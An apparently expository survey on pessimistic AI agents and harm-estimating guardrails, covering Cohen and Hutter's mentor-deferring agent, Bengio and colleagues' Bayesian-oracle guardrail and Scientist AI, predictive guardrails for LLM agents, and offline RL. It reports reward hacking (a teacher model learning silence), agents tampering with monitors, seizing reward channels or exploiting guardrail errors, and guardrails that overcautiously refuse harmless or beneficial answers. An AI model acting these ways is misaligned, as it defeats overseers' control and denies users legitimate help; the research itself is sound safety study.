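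## An idealised agent that plans for the worst of its likely models

A maxmin system with a fixed set of models keeps every model, however improbable the evidence makes it, and the axioms behind the rule don't guarantee that the system will do little harm. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that instead applies maxmin only to the models it currently considers most probable. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent of this kind will probably not be the first to cause a given type of event, even if nobody has told it that the event would be a disaster.

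### Choosing among the likely models

At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its goal is a high discounted sum of rewards. Its models predict the next observation and reward from the whole history, so it doesn't need to assume that the current state contains everything relevant, which is the assumption in a Markov decision process. It can consider infinitely many models, each with a prior weight.

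Before each action, the agent follows the same procedure:

1. It updates the weights of its models by Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds *b*, a number between 0 and 1. These models form its plausible set.
3. It finds the maxmin policy for this set.
4. It either takes the first action of that policy or lets a mentor choose.

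Without a mentor, the agent's choice in the three-model example depends on *b* as follows:

| Value of *b* | Models in the set | Worst value of acting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 1% | 9 | Act |
| From 0.6 to just under 0.9 | 1% and 5% | 5 | Act |
| 0.9 or more | 1%, 5% and 30% | −20 | Refuse |

The agent switches from acting to refusing when *b* reaches 0.9. The first two models have a combined weight of exactly 0.9, which no longer exceeds *b*, so the agent adds the 30% model.

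Evidence can reverse the refusal. With *b* = 0.95, the agent would act after observing three similar, independent actions that do no harm, because the 30% model would then drop out of the set. With *b* = 0.99, it would need to observe eight. Someone else would have to take these actions, since the agent refuses to.

The ranking also depends on how the designer divides the hypotheses. Suppose the designer replaces the 1% model with twelve almost identical versions, each with a weight of 0.05. The average estimate hardly changes, but the 30% model now ranks second, behind the 5% model, and the agent refuses once *b* reaches 0.3.

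### Asking the mentor

The mentor is a person, or a policy the designers already trust, that can choose an action for the agent. A pessimistic agent avoids actions whose effects it doesn't know, so it would learn little on its own.

The agent also has a set of hypotheses about how the mentor behaves, which it updates whenever the mentor acts. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world model and one mentor hypothesis at random, according to their weights, and works out what the mentor's choices would be worth if both were true. It defers if that value exceeds the worst-case value of its own policy by more than a random positive amount. Suppose its own policy has a worst-case value of 0.5, the mentor's choices would be worth 0.8, and the random amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The agent then defers with probability 0.15.

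The agent also defers whenever every policy has a worst-case value of 0. This happens if one model in the set predicts no reward whatever the agent does. Plain maxmin then has no basis for choosing a policy, but this agent can ask for help.

### Why new events look bad

Suppose nobody has deleted a company's main database since the agent started work. Consider a second model that makes the same predictions as the true model of the world until somebody deletes the database, then predicts zero reward forever. Both models fit the observations so far equally well, so the evidence can't have lowered the second model's weight relative to the true model's. If *b* is high enough to include the second model, any policy that starts by deleting the database has a worst-case value of 0. The agent will choose a policy with a positive worst-case value or, if there isn't one, defer to the mentor.

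Nobody has to describe the deletion to the agent or say that it would be bad. A similar twin exists for every event that the models have enough computing power to recognise, so designers need only an upper limit on how hard the event is to recognise. Familiar actions don't prompt the same caution. If the mentor has often restarted a server and received a normal reward afterwards, a twin that predicts zero reward after a restart has already made wrong predictions.

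Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent never causes the event for the first time with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − *b*)/w

where w is the twin's prior weight. They assume that the true model is among those the agent considers and has a positive prior weight.

The proof uses the fact that, until the event happens, the twin's weight stays at a fixed fraction *c* of the true model's. The twin must be in the set whenever its weight exceeds 1 − *b*, because the other models' weights then add up to less than *b*. It can therefore drop out only if the true model's weight falls to (1 − *b*)/*c* or lower. An unlucky run of observations could cause this, but the probability that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/*k* of its starting value is at most 1/*k*. Here *k* is *cm*/(1 − *b*), where *m* is the true model's starting weight. Since *cm* is the twin's prior weight *w*, the chance that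 the twin drops out before the event is at most (1 − *b*)/*w*.

This can require a *b* very close to 1. If the true model has a prior weight of 1% and the twin has a thousandth of that, w is 0.00001. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, the designer must set *b* to at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make all the decisions at first, so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. If its weight rises to 0.5, a *b* of 0.999995 is enough. The theorem gives no guarantee for events whose twins have a weight below 1 − *b*.

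### Harm the theorem doesn't cover

The theorem covers actions that immediately cause an event E. Cohen (posting as michaelcohen, 2020) points out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that "taking an action that will probably cause E later" is also an event, so the theorem can cover delayed harm too. But such an event may be harder to recognise than E, and recognising it may therefore take more computing power than the models have. More complex events also require a higher *b*.

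One of Cohen and Hutter's examples shows a further gap. A mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. The agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of *b*. An outside observer looking for a slight bias will therefore eventually become 99% certain that the coin isn't fair. This would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice.

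The moment the observer becomes 99% certain is a new event, so a very pessimistic agent will probably not make the choice that causes it. But the event is certain to happen, so the mentor probably makes that choice instead. In the same way, an agent could bring a system close to disaster and leave the final step to a mentor who doesn't know how close it is.

The theorem does not protect against kinds of harm that have already happened. Suppose the mentor once deleted a customer's files by mistake, and the agent received a normal reward afterwards. This refutes the twin that predicted zero reward, and the agent may delete files again if doing so increases its reward. Many everyday harms, such as bad medical advice, would soon have a precedent, so the theorem is more useful against disasters that have never happened.

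### Keeping up with the mentor

Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually comes arbitrarily close to the mentor's or exceeds it, and the probability of deferring to the mentor approaches 0. In the long run, all the models in the set correctly predict the results of the actions that the agent and the mentor keep taking, so the agent stops underestimating the value of those actions. It can then do at least as well as the mentor on its own and has less and less reason to defer.

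These results don't limit how long the learning may take, and they compare the agent with the mentor from whatever situation the agent is already in. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that an agent can meet such a standard after ruining everything, because the mentor could do no better from there. Their own standard starts both in the same situation and compares their total rewards, so a ruinous early mistake counts against the agent.

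An agent can provably meet this standard while asking for help less and less often. It asks when its situation differs too much from every situation in which the mentor demonstrated the action it is considering. This works only if an action that is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. The agent can also need a lot of help. If ten numbers describe each situation, making the task 1,000 times longer raises the proven upper limit on the number of questions about 730-fold.

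An agent may have to rely on help to some extent. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that rarely asks for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would always avoid one. This doesn't contradict Cohen and Hutter, who assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true one about the mentor and who allow unlimited time.

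An agent without a mentor could instead decline to act in unfamiliar situations. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) gives an algorithm that does this and still learns to perform well when its inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. But if every input is very unlike what the agent knows, it has no safe way to find out which actions are beneficial.

### The loss of useful novelty

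The twin argument applies to a new vaccine as well as a new disaster, because both are unprecedented. Cohen and Hutter prove that, as *b* approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action that the mentor would never take, provided the models can recognise such actions. The agent can still improve on the mentor, as it does with the coin, by choosing the mentor's better actions more often than the mentor does.

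Cohen and Hutter expect a 99% pessimistic agent to outperform people at many tasks, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. The argument is plausible, but the safety bound may require a *b* much closer to 1 than 0.99 is. In the forum post, Cohen is unsure how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, replied that it wasn't clear whether any method of this kind could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other AI techniques.

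Less pessimism might be enough to prevent one danger. Suppose an agent has two models of its reward. Under one, the reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and under the other it depends on which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. An averaging agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set would expect little reward from this, because it would displease the operators. Cohen thinks the agent would avoid this behaviour at a much lower *b* than the theorem requires for the event that everyone is about to die. The argument is informal and assumes the operator model has enough weight to be in the set.

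Experiments give some reason to worry about excessive pessimism. In a 2003 study cited by Cohen and Hutter, Chris Gaskett found that maximising the worst possible return did more harm than good. That rule considers only the worst possible outcome, so it is more extreme than planning for the worst likely model. But the difference shrinks as *b* approaches 1, because for almost any disaster, a large enough set will contain a model that predicts it.

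### Pessimism about what a person would do

Later work applied the same idea to imitation. Developers often train a language model to earn reward while limiting how far its behaviour moves from that of a model that predicts human text, as measured by relative entropy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this limit is unreliable when the predictor averages over its hypotheses. In a new situation, a careful predictor can't rule out many actions that a person would never take, so it gives them some probability, which an agent seeking reward can exploit.

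They tested part of this argument by training a language model to play a teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. When they allowed the larger of two departures from the original model, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student's empty replies counted as neutral. Switching to silence used much of the allowed departure, but staying silent used very little more. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the original teacher in about 89% of comparisons. The result was bad but not catastrophic, and it supports the claim that agents exploit simple behaviours that a predictor can't exclude.

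Their alternative uses the imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its likely models of the person assigns. Suppose three models with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an action probabilities of 20%, 10% and 0. The weighted average is 15%, but the pessimistic imitator gives the action 0. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1 across all actions, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask for help. If the true model of the person stays in the set, an agent that has to stay close to this imitator can't do anything the person would never do. Cohen and colleagues accept that this could prevent the agent from reaching the highest levels of performance.

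### Computing the worst case

No computer could run Cohen and Hutter's agent on a complicated task. Their approximate algorithm considers every possible history up to a planning horizon, which is 44 steps with a discount factor of 0.9 and an allowed error of 0.01. With only two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are more than 10³⁹ histories. The algorithm also searches for the worst model again at each future step. Like a robust Markov decision process, it can therefore combine the worst parts of different models and be more pessimistic than the agent it is meant to approximate.

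AIXI, the standard idealised agent that averages over its models, is not computable either, so pessimism is not the only obstacle to computability. Some of AIXI's models stop making predictions at some point. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) found in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that treating everything after that point as completely unknown can make expected utility slightly easier to compute, in theory, than treating it as the agent's death.

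A team described in *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* built a simpler version of the pessimistic agent. It learns a range of possible values for each action and compares actions using a value from the lower half of each range. In a finite test environment, the agent outperformed its mentor and eventually stopped asking for help. This is encouraging, but Cohen and Hutter's proof doesn't cover the simpler method, and an agent meets few unexpected situations in a small environment.

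*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies a more limited problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an option and sees the result. Each hypothesis describes the world only partly, and an adversary decides the rest, so the learner doesn't need a complete model of the truth. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for a case with linear rewards and linear constraints on outcomes. The algorithm's total shortfall from the best worst-case reward grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds. Several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard.

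## A guardrail that trusts the most cautious plausible theory

Cohen and Hutter's agent is pessimistic when making its own plans. A *guardrail* instead checks each action that another system proposes and blocks it if the estimated probability of harm is above a limit. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024; conference version 2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose taking this estimate from the most pessimistic model that is still plausible, and prove that such an estimate is unlikely to be too low.

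They call the models "theories". A theory can cover what "harm" means as well as how the world works, so the guardrail can keep several interpretations if a designer's description of harm is ambiguous.

### The committee argument

Bengio and colleagues ask readers to imagine a committee of wise people, each with a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. Suppose nine of ten members put an action's probability of harm at 1% and the tenth puts it at 60%. The average is 6.9%, so a guardrail with a limit of 10% would allow the action, which would be a serious mistake if the tenth member is right. The highest estimate can't be too low, because one of the ten estimates is correct.

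The argument is valid, but it allows the highest estimate to be far too high. A single member who expected disaster from every action would make the committee block them all. Some theories also fit the data better than others, so a guardrail should be able to ignore the least plausible ones. It is hard to do this without also ignoring the correct one.

### Independent data

The simpler of two theorems assumes that the observations are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. The guardrail multiplies each model's weight by its estimate of the probability of harm, then adopts the estimate of the model with the highest product. In the three-model example, the products are 0.006 for the 1% model, 0.015 for the 5% model and 0.03 for the 30% model. The guardrail therefore uses the 30% estimate and blocks the action, because the limit is 10%.

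With enough data, the estimate chosen this way is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The true model's weight approaches 1, provided that it started above 0 and that no two models predict the data identically, so it eventually becomes the highest weight and stays the highest. Suppose the true model then has weight w and harm estimate h, and the guardrail picks a model with weight w′ and estimate h′. Because the guardrail picks the model with the highest product of weight and estimate, w′h′ ≥ wh. Since w ≥ w′, it follows that wh′ ≥ w′h′ ≥ wh, and dividing by w gives h′ ≥ h.

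The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, and with less than that the estimate can be too low. Suppose the 30% model is true, but the first three similar actions do no harm, which has a probability of 34%. The 5% model now has the highest product, so the guardrail would allow an action with a 30% chance of harm.

The theorem also requires that no two models predict the data identically, which is restrictive. In the previous section, the true model and its twin made the same predictions until somebody deleted the company's main database. If the data never include a deletion, no amount of data can distinguish the two models, and the theorem doesn't apply. It therefore doesn't cover many unprecedented harms.

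### Dependent data

An agent's observations usually depend on what it did earlier, so the second theorem drops the assumption of independence. It also allows models that make the same predictions. The true model's weight may then never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall very far.

The proof follows the inverse of that weight, 1/w, which rises when the true model loses support. By Bayes' rule, each observation changes it as follows:

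new 1/w = old 1/w × (average probability of the observation over all models) / (its probability under the true model)

The expected value of the new 1/w is the sum of its values after each possible observation, each multiplied by that observation's true probability. The true probability cancels the denominator, which leaves the old 1/w times the sum of the average probabilities. That sum is at most 1, so the expected value of 1/w never rises. Mathematicians call a process with this property a *supermartingale*.

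We can check this with the three-model example. Suppose the 30% model is true. Its weight w starts at 0.1, so 1/w starts at 10. If the action does harm, the weight rises to 0.588 and 1/w falls to 1.7. If it doesn't, the weight falls to 0.074 and 1/w rises to about 13.56. The expected value of 1/w is therefore 0.3 × 1.7 + 0.7 × 13.56, which is 10 again.

Bengio and colleagues compare 1/w to the price of a share that never earns its holder an expected profit. If such a share had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20 times its starting price, a buyer could expect a profit by waiting for that price and selling. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, generalizes this to any supermartingale that is never negative. The probability that it ever reaches 1/d times its starting value is at most d. The true model's weight therefore has a probability of at least 1 − d of never falling below d times its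 prior weight. Cohen and Hutter's safety proof relies on the same fact.

The guardrail can use this to choose its plausible set. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least c times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The combined weight is never more than 1, so every model with a weight of at least c stays in. If c is less than d times the true model's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − d, the true model stays in the set at every step. As long as the true model is in the set, the highest estimate in the set is at least the true probability of harm for every action the system might propose.

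In the three-model example, the smallest prior weight is 0.1. With d = 0.05, c must be below 0.005 for the guarantee to hold whichever model is true. If c is just under that figure, the 30% model drops out only after ten harmless actions in a row. If the 30% model is true, the probability of such a run is about 2.8%, which is within the 5% that the theorem allows.

The requirement becomes much stricter with more models. With 1,024 models that start equally likely, each has a prior weight of about 0.00098, so c must be below about 0.00005. The guardrail must then consider models that the evidence has made very improbable. No general proof can relax this requirement much, because Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which, with probability d, the true model's weight falls to about d times its prior and stays there.

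They also prove a much weaker bound that uses the product rule from the first theorem. This bound on the probability of harm is the highest product divided by d times the true model's prior weight. If the 30% model is true, the bound is 0.03/0.005, or 600%.

The set rule could also help prevent tampering. Suppose one model counts actual harm and another counts only the harm a monitoring system records. They make the same predictions while the monitor works, so the evidence can't favour the second over the first. If c is small enough, both will probably stay in the set until the monitor first fails. A guardrail that treats tampering as harm could therefore block the first attempt to disable the monitor.

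### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. Their bandit had ten arms, each with ten features that were either active or inactive. An arm's average reward was the number of its active features that appeared on a hidden list, and random noise made individual rewards vary. The agent could see the features and learned about the list from its rewards. It had one model for each of the 1,024 possible lists, all with the same prior weight.

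The bandit exploded, ending the episode, if a single reward exceeded a limit set at roughly the average reward expected of the best arm. The most rewarding arms were therefore the most dangerous, much as profit can conflict with safety in a business. An episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm. Each guardrail compared a different estimate of the probability of an explosion with the maximum allowed, and each result is an average over 10,000 episodes.

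| Guardrail | Estimate it used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True model | The real probability of an explosion | Almost no deaths with a strict limit, many with a limit of 10% |
| Averaging | The weighted average over all models | No deaths with a strict limit, frequent deaths with a looser one |
| Highest product | The model with the highest weight times harm | Few deaths and little reward |
| Plausible set | The highest estimate in the set | Few deaths and little reward when c was low, frequent deaths when c was near 1 |

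With intermediate values of c, the plausible-set guardrail performed about as well as averaging. It had more deaths and less reward in some settings, and the reverse in others. With low values of c, it rejected almost every arm, even when its limit was loose, because it usually overestimated harm.

Conditions were favourable for the theory, because the computer could calculate the weights exactly and the true model was always among the 1,024. Even so, the experiment gives little reason to prefer the worst plausible model to an average, since averaging with a strict limit also prevented every death. The guarantee didn't help in choosing a middling c, either. Under the theorem, the estimate in this setting is high enough with a probability of at least 1 − 1,024c, which is below zero for any c above about 0.001.

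A separate test measured how often the plausible-set estimate was at least as high as the truth. For larger values of c, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a 50% chance of exploding, the estimate was usually too low when c was large. The high overall rate came from less dangerous arms, where errors mattered less. A designer who checked only the overall rate could miss this.

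### Small risks over many steps

Even the guardrail that used the true probabilities let many agents die when its limit was 10%, because the limit applied to each action separately while the risk accumulated over the episode. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, each one is within the limit, but the agent's chance of surviving 25 steps is only 0.9²⁵, or about 7%.

To keep the risk over 25 steps below 5%, the limit on each step would have to be about 0.2%. This assumes that the guardrail knows the true probabilities. With the plausible-set rule, the true model may also drop out of the set, with probability up to d, so the total risk can be as high as d plus 25 times the limit, or about 10% if d is 5% and the limit is 0.2%. The theorem's d covers all the steps at once, but the rest of the risk grows with the number of steps, so a system that takes thousands of actions a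 day needs a far stricter limit than one that takes a few.

A stricter limit also makes the choice of models more important. In the three-model example, a limit of 0.2% would block the action even if the 1% model were certainly right.

### When no model is right

Both theorems assume *realizability*, meaning the true model is among those considered and has positive prior weight. The committee argument depends on this too, because even the highest estimate may be too low if no member is right.

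Bengio and colleagues describe how the guardrail can fail when none of its models is correct. Suppose an action does harm half the time, but the guardrail has only two models, one putting the probability of harm at 30% and the other at 70%. The models start with equal weights. Each harmless outcome multiplies the odds in favour of the 30% model by 7/3, and each harmful one divides them by the same amount. Since the two outcomes are equally common, the odds keep fluctuating and never settle on either model. Whenever harmless outcomes are ahead by four, the 70% model's weight is about 3%. A guardrail with c = 0.05 then drops that model and reports that the probability of harm is at most 30%, when it is actually 50%. It will keep making this mistake however much data it collects.

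With independent data, the weight concentrates on the models closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy. This is more reassuring for prediction than for safety, because relative entropy measures how well a model predicts the data as a whole. A model that predicts everyday events well but leaves out a rare disaster may be closer to the truth by this measure than one that includes the disaster but predicts everyday events slightly worse.

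Adding models makes realizability more plausible but reduces the average prior weight of each model. A theorem in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) also depends on the true environment's prior weight. The paper describes AIXI's prior, which covers an enormous range of computable environments and halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its description. If the true environment took 100 bits to describe, its weight would be about 8 × 10⁻³¹. With d = 0.05, c would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². A set that broad would probably contain a model that predicts harm from almost any action.

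### Too much caution

There is therefore a tradeoff between realizability and usefulness. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. They point out that a simple model may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from a harmless action. Their theorems show only that the guardrail's estimate is unlikely to be too low, and an estimate of 100% for every action would meet that standard.

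When the system blocks a harmless action, it never observes the outcome, so it can keep using the model that wrongly predicted harm. Cohen and Hutter's agent has the same problem, and Bengio and colleagues suggest the same remedy, a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. That would work for actions a person is willing to try, but not for those too new or too dangerous to demonstrate.

### Harm from refusing

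The guardrail also treats refusing as safe. This was true in the bandit experiment, where an episode simply ended when the guardrail rejected every arm. But suppose somebody asks a medical question, and the three models estimate the chance of harm from answering at 1%, 5% and 30%. All three estimate the chance of harm from refusing at 40%, because the person would put off treatment. A guardrail with a limit of 10% blocks the answer, even though refusing is worse under every model. A maxmin system would answer, because it compares the worst case of answering (30%) with the worst case of refusing (40%).

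The veto also doesn't account for benefits. In the original example, a limit of 10% gives the same result as maxmin because the action stops being worthwhile at that probability of harm. If the benefit were 50 instead of 10, acting would be worth 20 even under the 30% model, so a maxmin system would act, but the guardrail would still block the action.

One remedy is to apply the same test to refusing, but in the medical case the guardrail would then veto both options. It needs a safe fallback, and there may not be one. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) treats this as a control problem. It evaluates each starting state by how close an agent would come to failure while doing its best to avoid it. A guardrail can find a safe action only if some policy avoids failure from that state onward. For a system halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new server, there may be no such policy,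 since stopping could be as harmful as continuing. In that case, the guardrail would have had to intervene earlier.

Another remedy is to define harm as a comparison. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes causal accounts, in which a decision harms someone if it causes the harm, from counterfactual accounts, in which it harms them if they would have been better off without it. On a counterfactual account, answering the medical question does not harm a person who would have been just as ill without an answer. A designer could use the counterfactual definition, because the theorems of Bengio and colleagues apply to any harm that either occurs or doesn't. The models would then have to predict what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observes.

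### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later proposal, builds the comparison into the guardrail. It describes a system called Scientist AI, whose central part is a predictor that estimates the probability that statements are true. The predictor's training data present most text as claims that somebody made, so it can learn that a person said something without treating it as a fact. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. This is meant to remove any incentive to understate a danger in order to bring about some result.

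Its guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it doesn't. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the *log-odds* of harm, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) where p is the probability of harm, by a set amount or more. In the medical example, answering lowers the average probability of harm from 40% to 5.1%, so the guardrail allows the answer.

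This guardrail's harm estimate approximates the ordinary Bayesian average rather than coming from the most pessimistic plausible model, so the rule is ambiguity neutral. The designer adds caution by setting the threshold conservatively, to allow for errors in that approximation.

Measuring harm relative to withholding solves only part of the problem. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues assume that withholding is the conservative option and say that cases where it is itself risky need separate analysis. The rule still ignores benefits other than reduced harm. Log-odds also treat some very different changes alike. Raising the probability of harm from one in a million to ten in a million adds about 2.3, and so does raising it from 50% to 91%. A threshold strict enough to prevent the second change would therefore also block many answers whose risk is tiny.

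Small increases can add up here too. Suppose each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05, and these increases add together. The probability of harm then rises from 1% to about 60%, even though a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would have allowed every answer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set a separate limit for the whole series of answers, but they assume without proof that a perfect predictor's guardrail would stay within it. They suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers, which would require a rule for how the individual risks combine.

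Their main theorem is about training rather than disagreement among models. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose guardrail would allow too much added harm overall. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained predictors with similar errors, multiplied by the most that training can increase such a share. If both factors are small, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

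To explain why the share might be small, they imagine a mental-health chatbot that could harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 conversation turns for each of them. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number depends heavily on that assumption, because a predictor that had never learned to recognise slow manipulation might make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason.

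Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that neither quantity can be calculated directly in practice. They exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Their safety guarantee is relative to what the evidence supports, so it doesn't cover dangers that are missing from the evidence. They also assume realizability, arguing that their models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length.

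### Predictive guardrails on language-model agents

Nobody has yet shown how to calculate the weights, or find the most cautious plausible model, quickly enough for a realistic system. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate both. They warn that such estimates will contain errors, which an agent might learn to exploit by proposing actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates.

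Simpler guardrails already run on language-model agents. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe one for agents that operate a computer. A language model predicts the immediate and later consequences of each proposed action. For example, changing the computer's main version of Python can get a project running but break other software that depends on it. The model checks the predicted consequences against written safety policies. If the violations are too serious, the guardrail rejects the action and tells the agent why, so that it can make a new plan. Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks, and task performance up to 21.4% better than with guardrails that judge only the current step.

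Later tests were less encouraging. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had no predictions, agents that could ask for them, and agents whose actions had to pass a predictive check. The table compares the first group with the last. The agents worked on digital office tasks, scored from 0 to 100, and simulated household tasks, measured by the share completed with confirmed safety.

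| Agent | Office safety, without → with check | Office completion, without → with check | Safe household success, without → with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

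The check made all four agents safer at office work, but three of them completed less of it. On household tasks, it helped one agent and made the other three slightly or clearly worse. With the check, the agents used about 6.3 times as many tokens on office tasks and 3.2 times as many on household tasks.

When consulting the predictor was optional, agents did so in 25% to 47% of office tasks. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but the change corrected an unsafe action in at most 20% of cases. Some took a favourable forecast as permission. One, for example, published something after a forecast of zero risk without checking further.

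The predictions often missed danger. Zhao and colleagues found that several predictors missed many more risks when they had to predict beyond the current action, although their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Accuracy is misleading when most actions are harmless. If 5% of actions are dangerous, a predictor that labels every action safe is right 95% of the time.

They also replaced the explanations that the check gave the Qwen agent with irrelevant text, which raised office safety by about 3.5 points and lowered completion by about 10.5. This suggests that a good explanation helps an agent find another way to finish its task. It doesn't show that accurate predictions are useless for safety, because the check still used the original verdict on whether an action was risky. When they reversed the verdicts as well, the safety score was 90.1, the highest of all, but the completion score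 was only 13.7. An agent that does very little breaks few rules, so a guardrail's safety score is of little use without a measure of what the agent achieved.

In another variant, the check ran each action in a separate copy of the environment and used the actual result instead of a prediction. The agent scored 84.7 for safety and 78.3 for completion, no better than with ordinary predictions. Knowing the result of the next action didn't prevent violations later in the task.

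None of these guardrails keeps a weighted set of models or acts on the most pessimistic one, so the tests can't show whether that rule would do better. The theorems cover only the estimate of harm for each proposed action, but in the tests, the agents' results also depended on what they did after a guardrail blocked an action.

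## Pessimistic ensembles in offline reinforcement learning

Pessimism can be justified even for a system that has no aversion to ambiguity and aims only to maximize average reward. When a system picks the action with the highest estimated reward and the estimates are noisy, it tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. This is a serious problem in *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns a policy from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or logs of human driving, and can't try actions to check its estimates.

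### Why the highest estimate is often too high

Suppose a system has to choose one of ten repair procedures. Its dataset contains 100 uses of one procedure, whose true average reward is 1, and one use of each of the other nine, whose true average rewards are 0. Each procedure's rewards vary around its true average with a standard deviation of 1. The system estimates each procedure's value by its average reward in the dataset.

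The estimate for the well-tested procedure will be close to 1, because averaging 100 rewards cuts the standard deviation to 0.1. Each of the other nine estimates is a single reward, which is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the nine is about 1.5 on average. A system that picks the highest estimate will therefore pick one of the useless procedures about 79% of the time.

Each of the ten estimates is unbiased on its own, but choosing among them introduces bias, because a barely tested procedure is usually chosen only if its one result was lucky. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) describes this as a spurious correlation, since the same data determine both the choice and the errors in the estimates.

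A system that could experiment would soon correct the mistake, because it would use the procedure again, probably get a lower reward than estimated, and reduce its estimate. Optimism can even help such a system, and many online methods add a bonus to uncertain estimates so that the system tries unfamiliar actions. An offline learner can't test its estimates, so Jin and colleagues subtract a penalty from uncertain ones instead.

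Overestimation gets worse in tasks with many steps, because a learner usually calculates an action's value from the immediate reward and its own estimate of what will follow. If it overestimates one situation, it also overestimates the actions that lead there.

### Lower confidence bounds

The penalty should be larger for actions with less data. A simple version scores each procedure by its estimate minus 2/√n, where n is the number of times it appears in the dataset. The well-tested procedure's penalty is 0.2, so it scores about 0.8. Each of the others has a penalty of 2, so its single reward has to be above about 2.8 for it to be chosen. The system now picks a useless procedure only about 2% of the time.

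This score is a *lower confidence bound*, a value that the true average probably exceeds. The rule also comes with a guarantee. Suppose every estimate is within its penalty of the truth. Let m and m* be the true averages of the chosen procedure and the best one, e and e* their estimates, and b and b* their penalties. Then

m* − m ≤ m* − (e − b) ≤ m* − (e* − b*) ≤ 2b*

The first step holds because the chosen procedure's true average is at least e − b. The second holds because the system chose the highest lower bound, and the third because e* is at least m* − b*. The system therefore falls short of the best procedure by at most twice that procedure's penalty. In the example, the shortfall is at most 0.4, however uncertain the estimates for the other nine procedures are.

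The penalties have to be large enough to cover the errors in all the estimates at once. With a penalty of 2/√n, each estimate has about a 95% chance of being within its penalty of the truth, but the chance that all ten are is only about 63%. Raising the penalty to 2.8/√n brings that chance to 95%, but it also raises the guaranteed limit on the shortfall to 0.56.

If the best procedure is one of the barely tested ones, the bound is too loose to be useful. But the same proof applies to any other procedure, so the system still does nearly as well as the best of the well-tested ones. Unlike the guardrail theorems of the previous section, this guarantee covers the reward the system earns, so an excessive penalty weakens it.

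For longer tasks, Jin and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the value of every action, subtracts a penalty, picks the action with the highest reduced value and passes that value back to the previous step. If the penalties are valid, the resulting policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the total penalty along the best policy's path.

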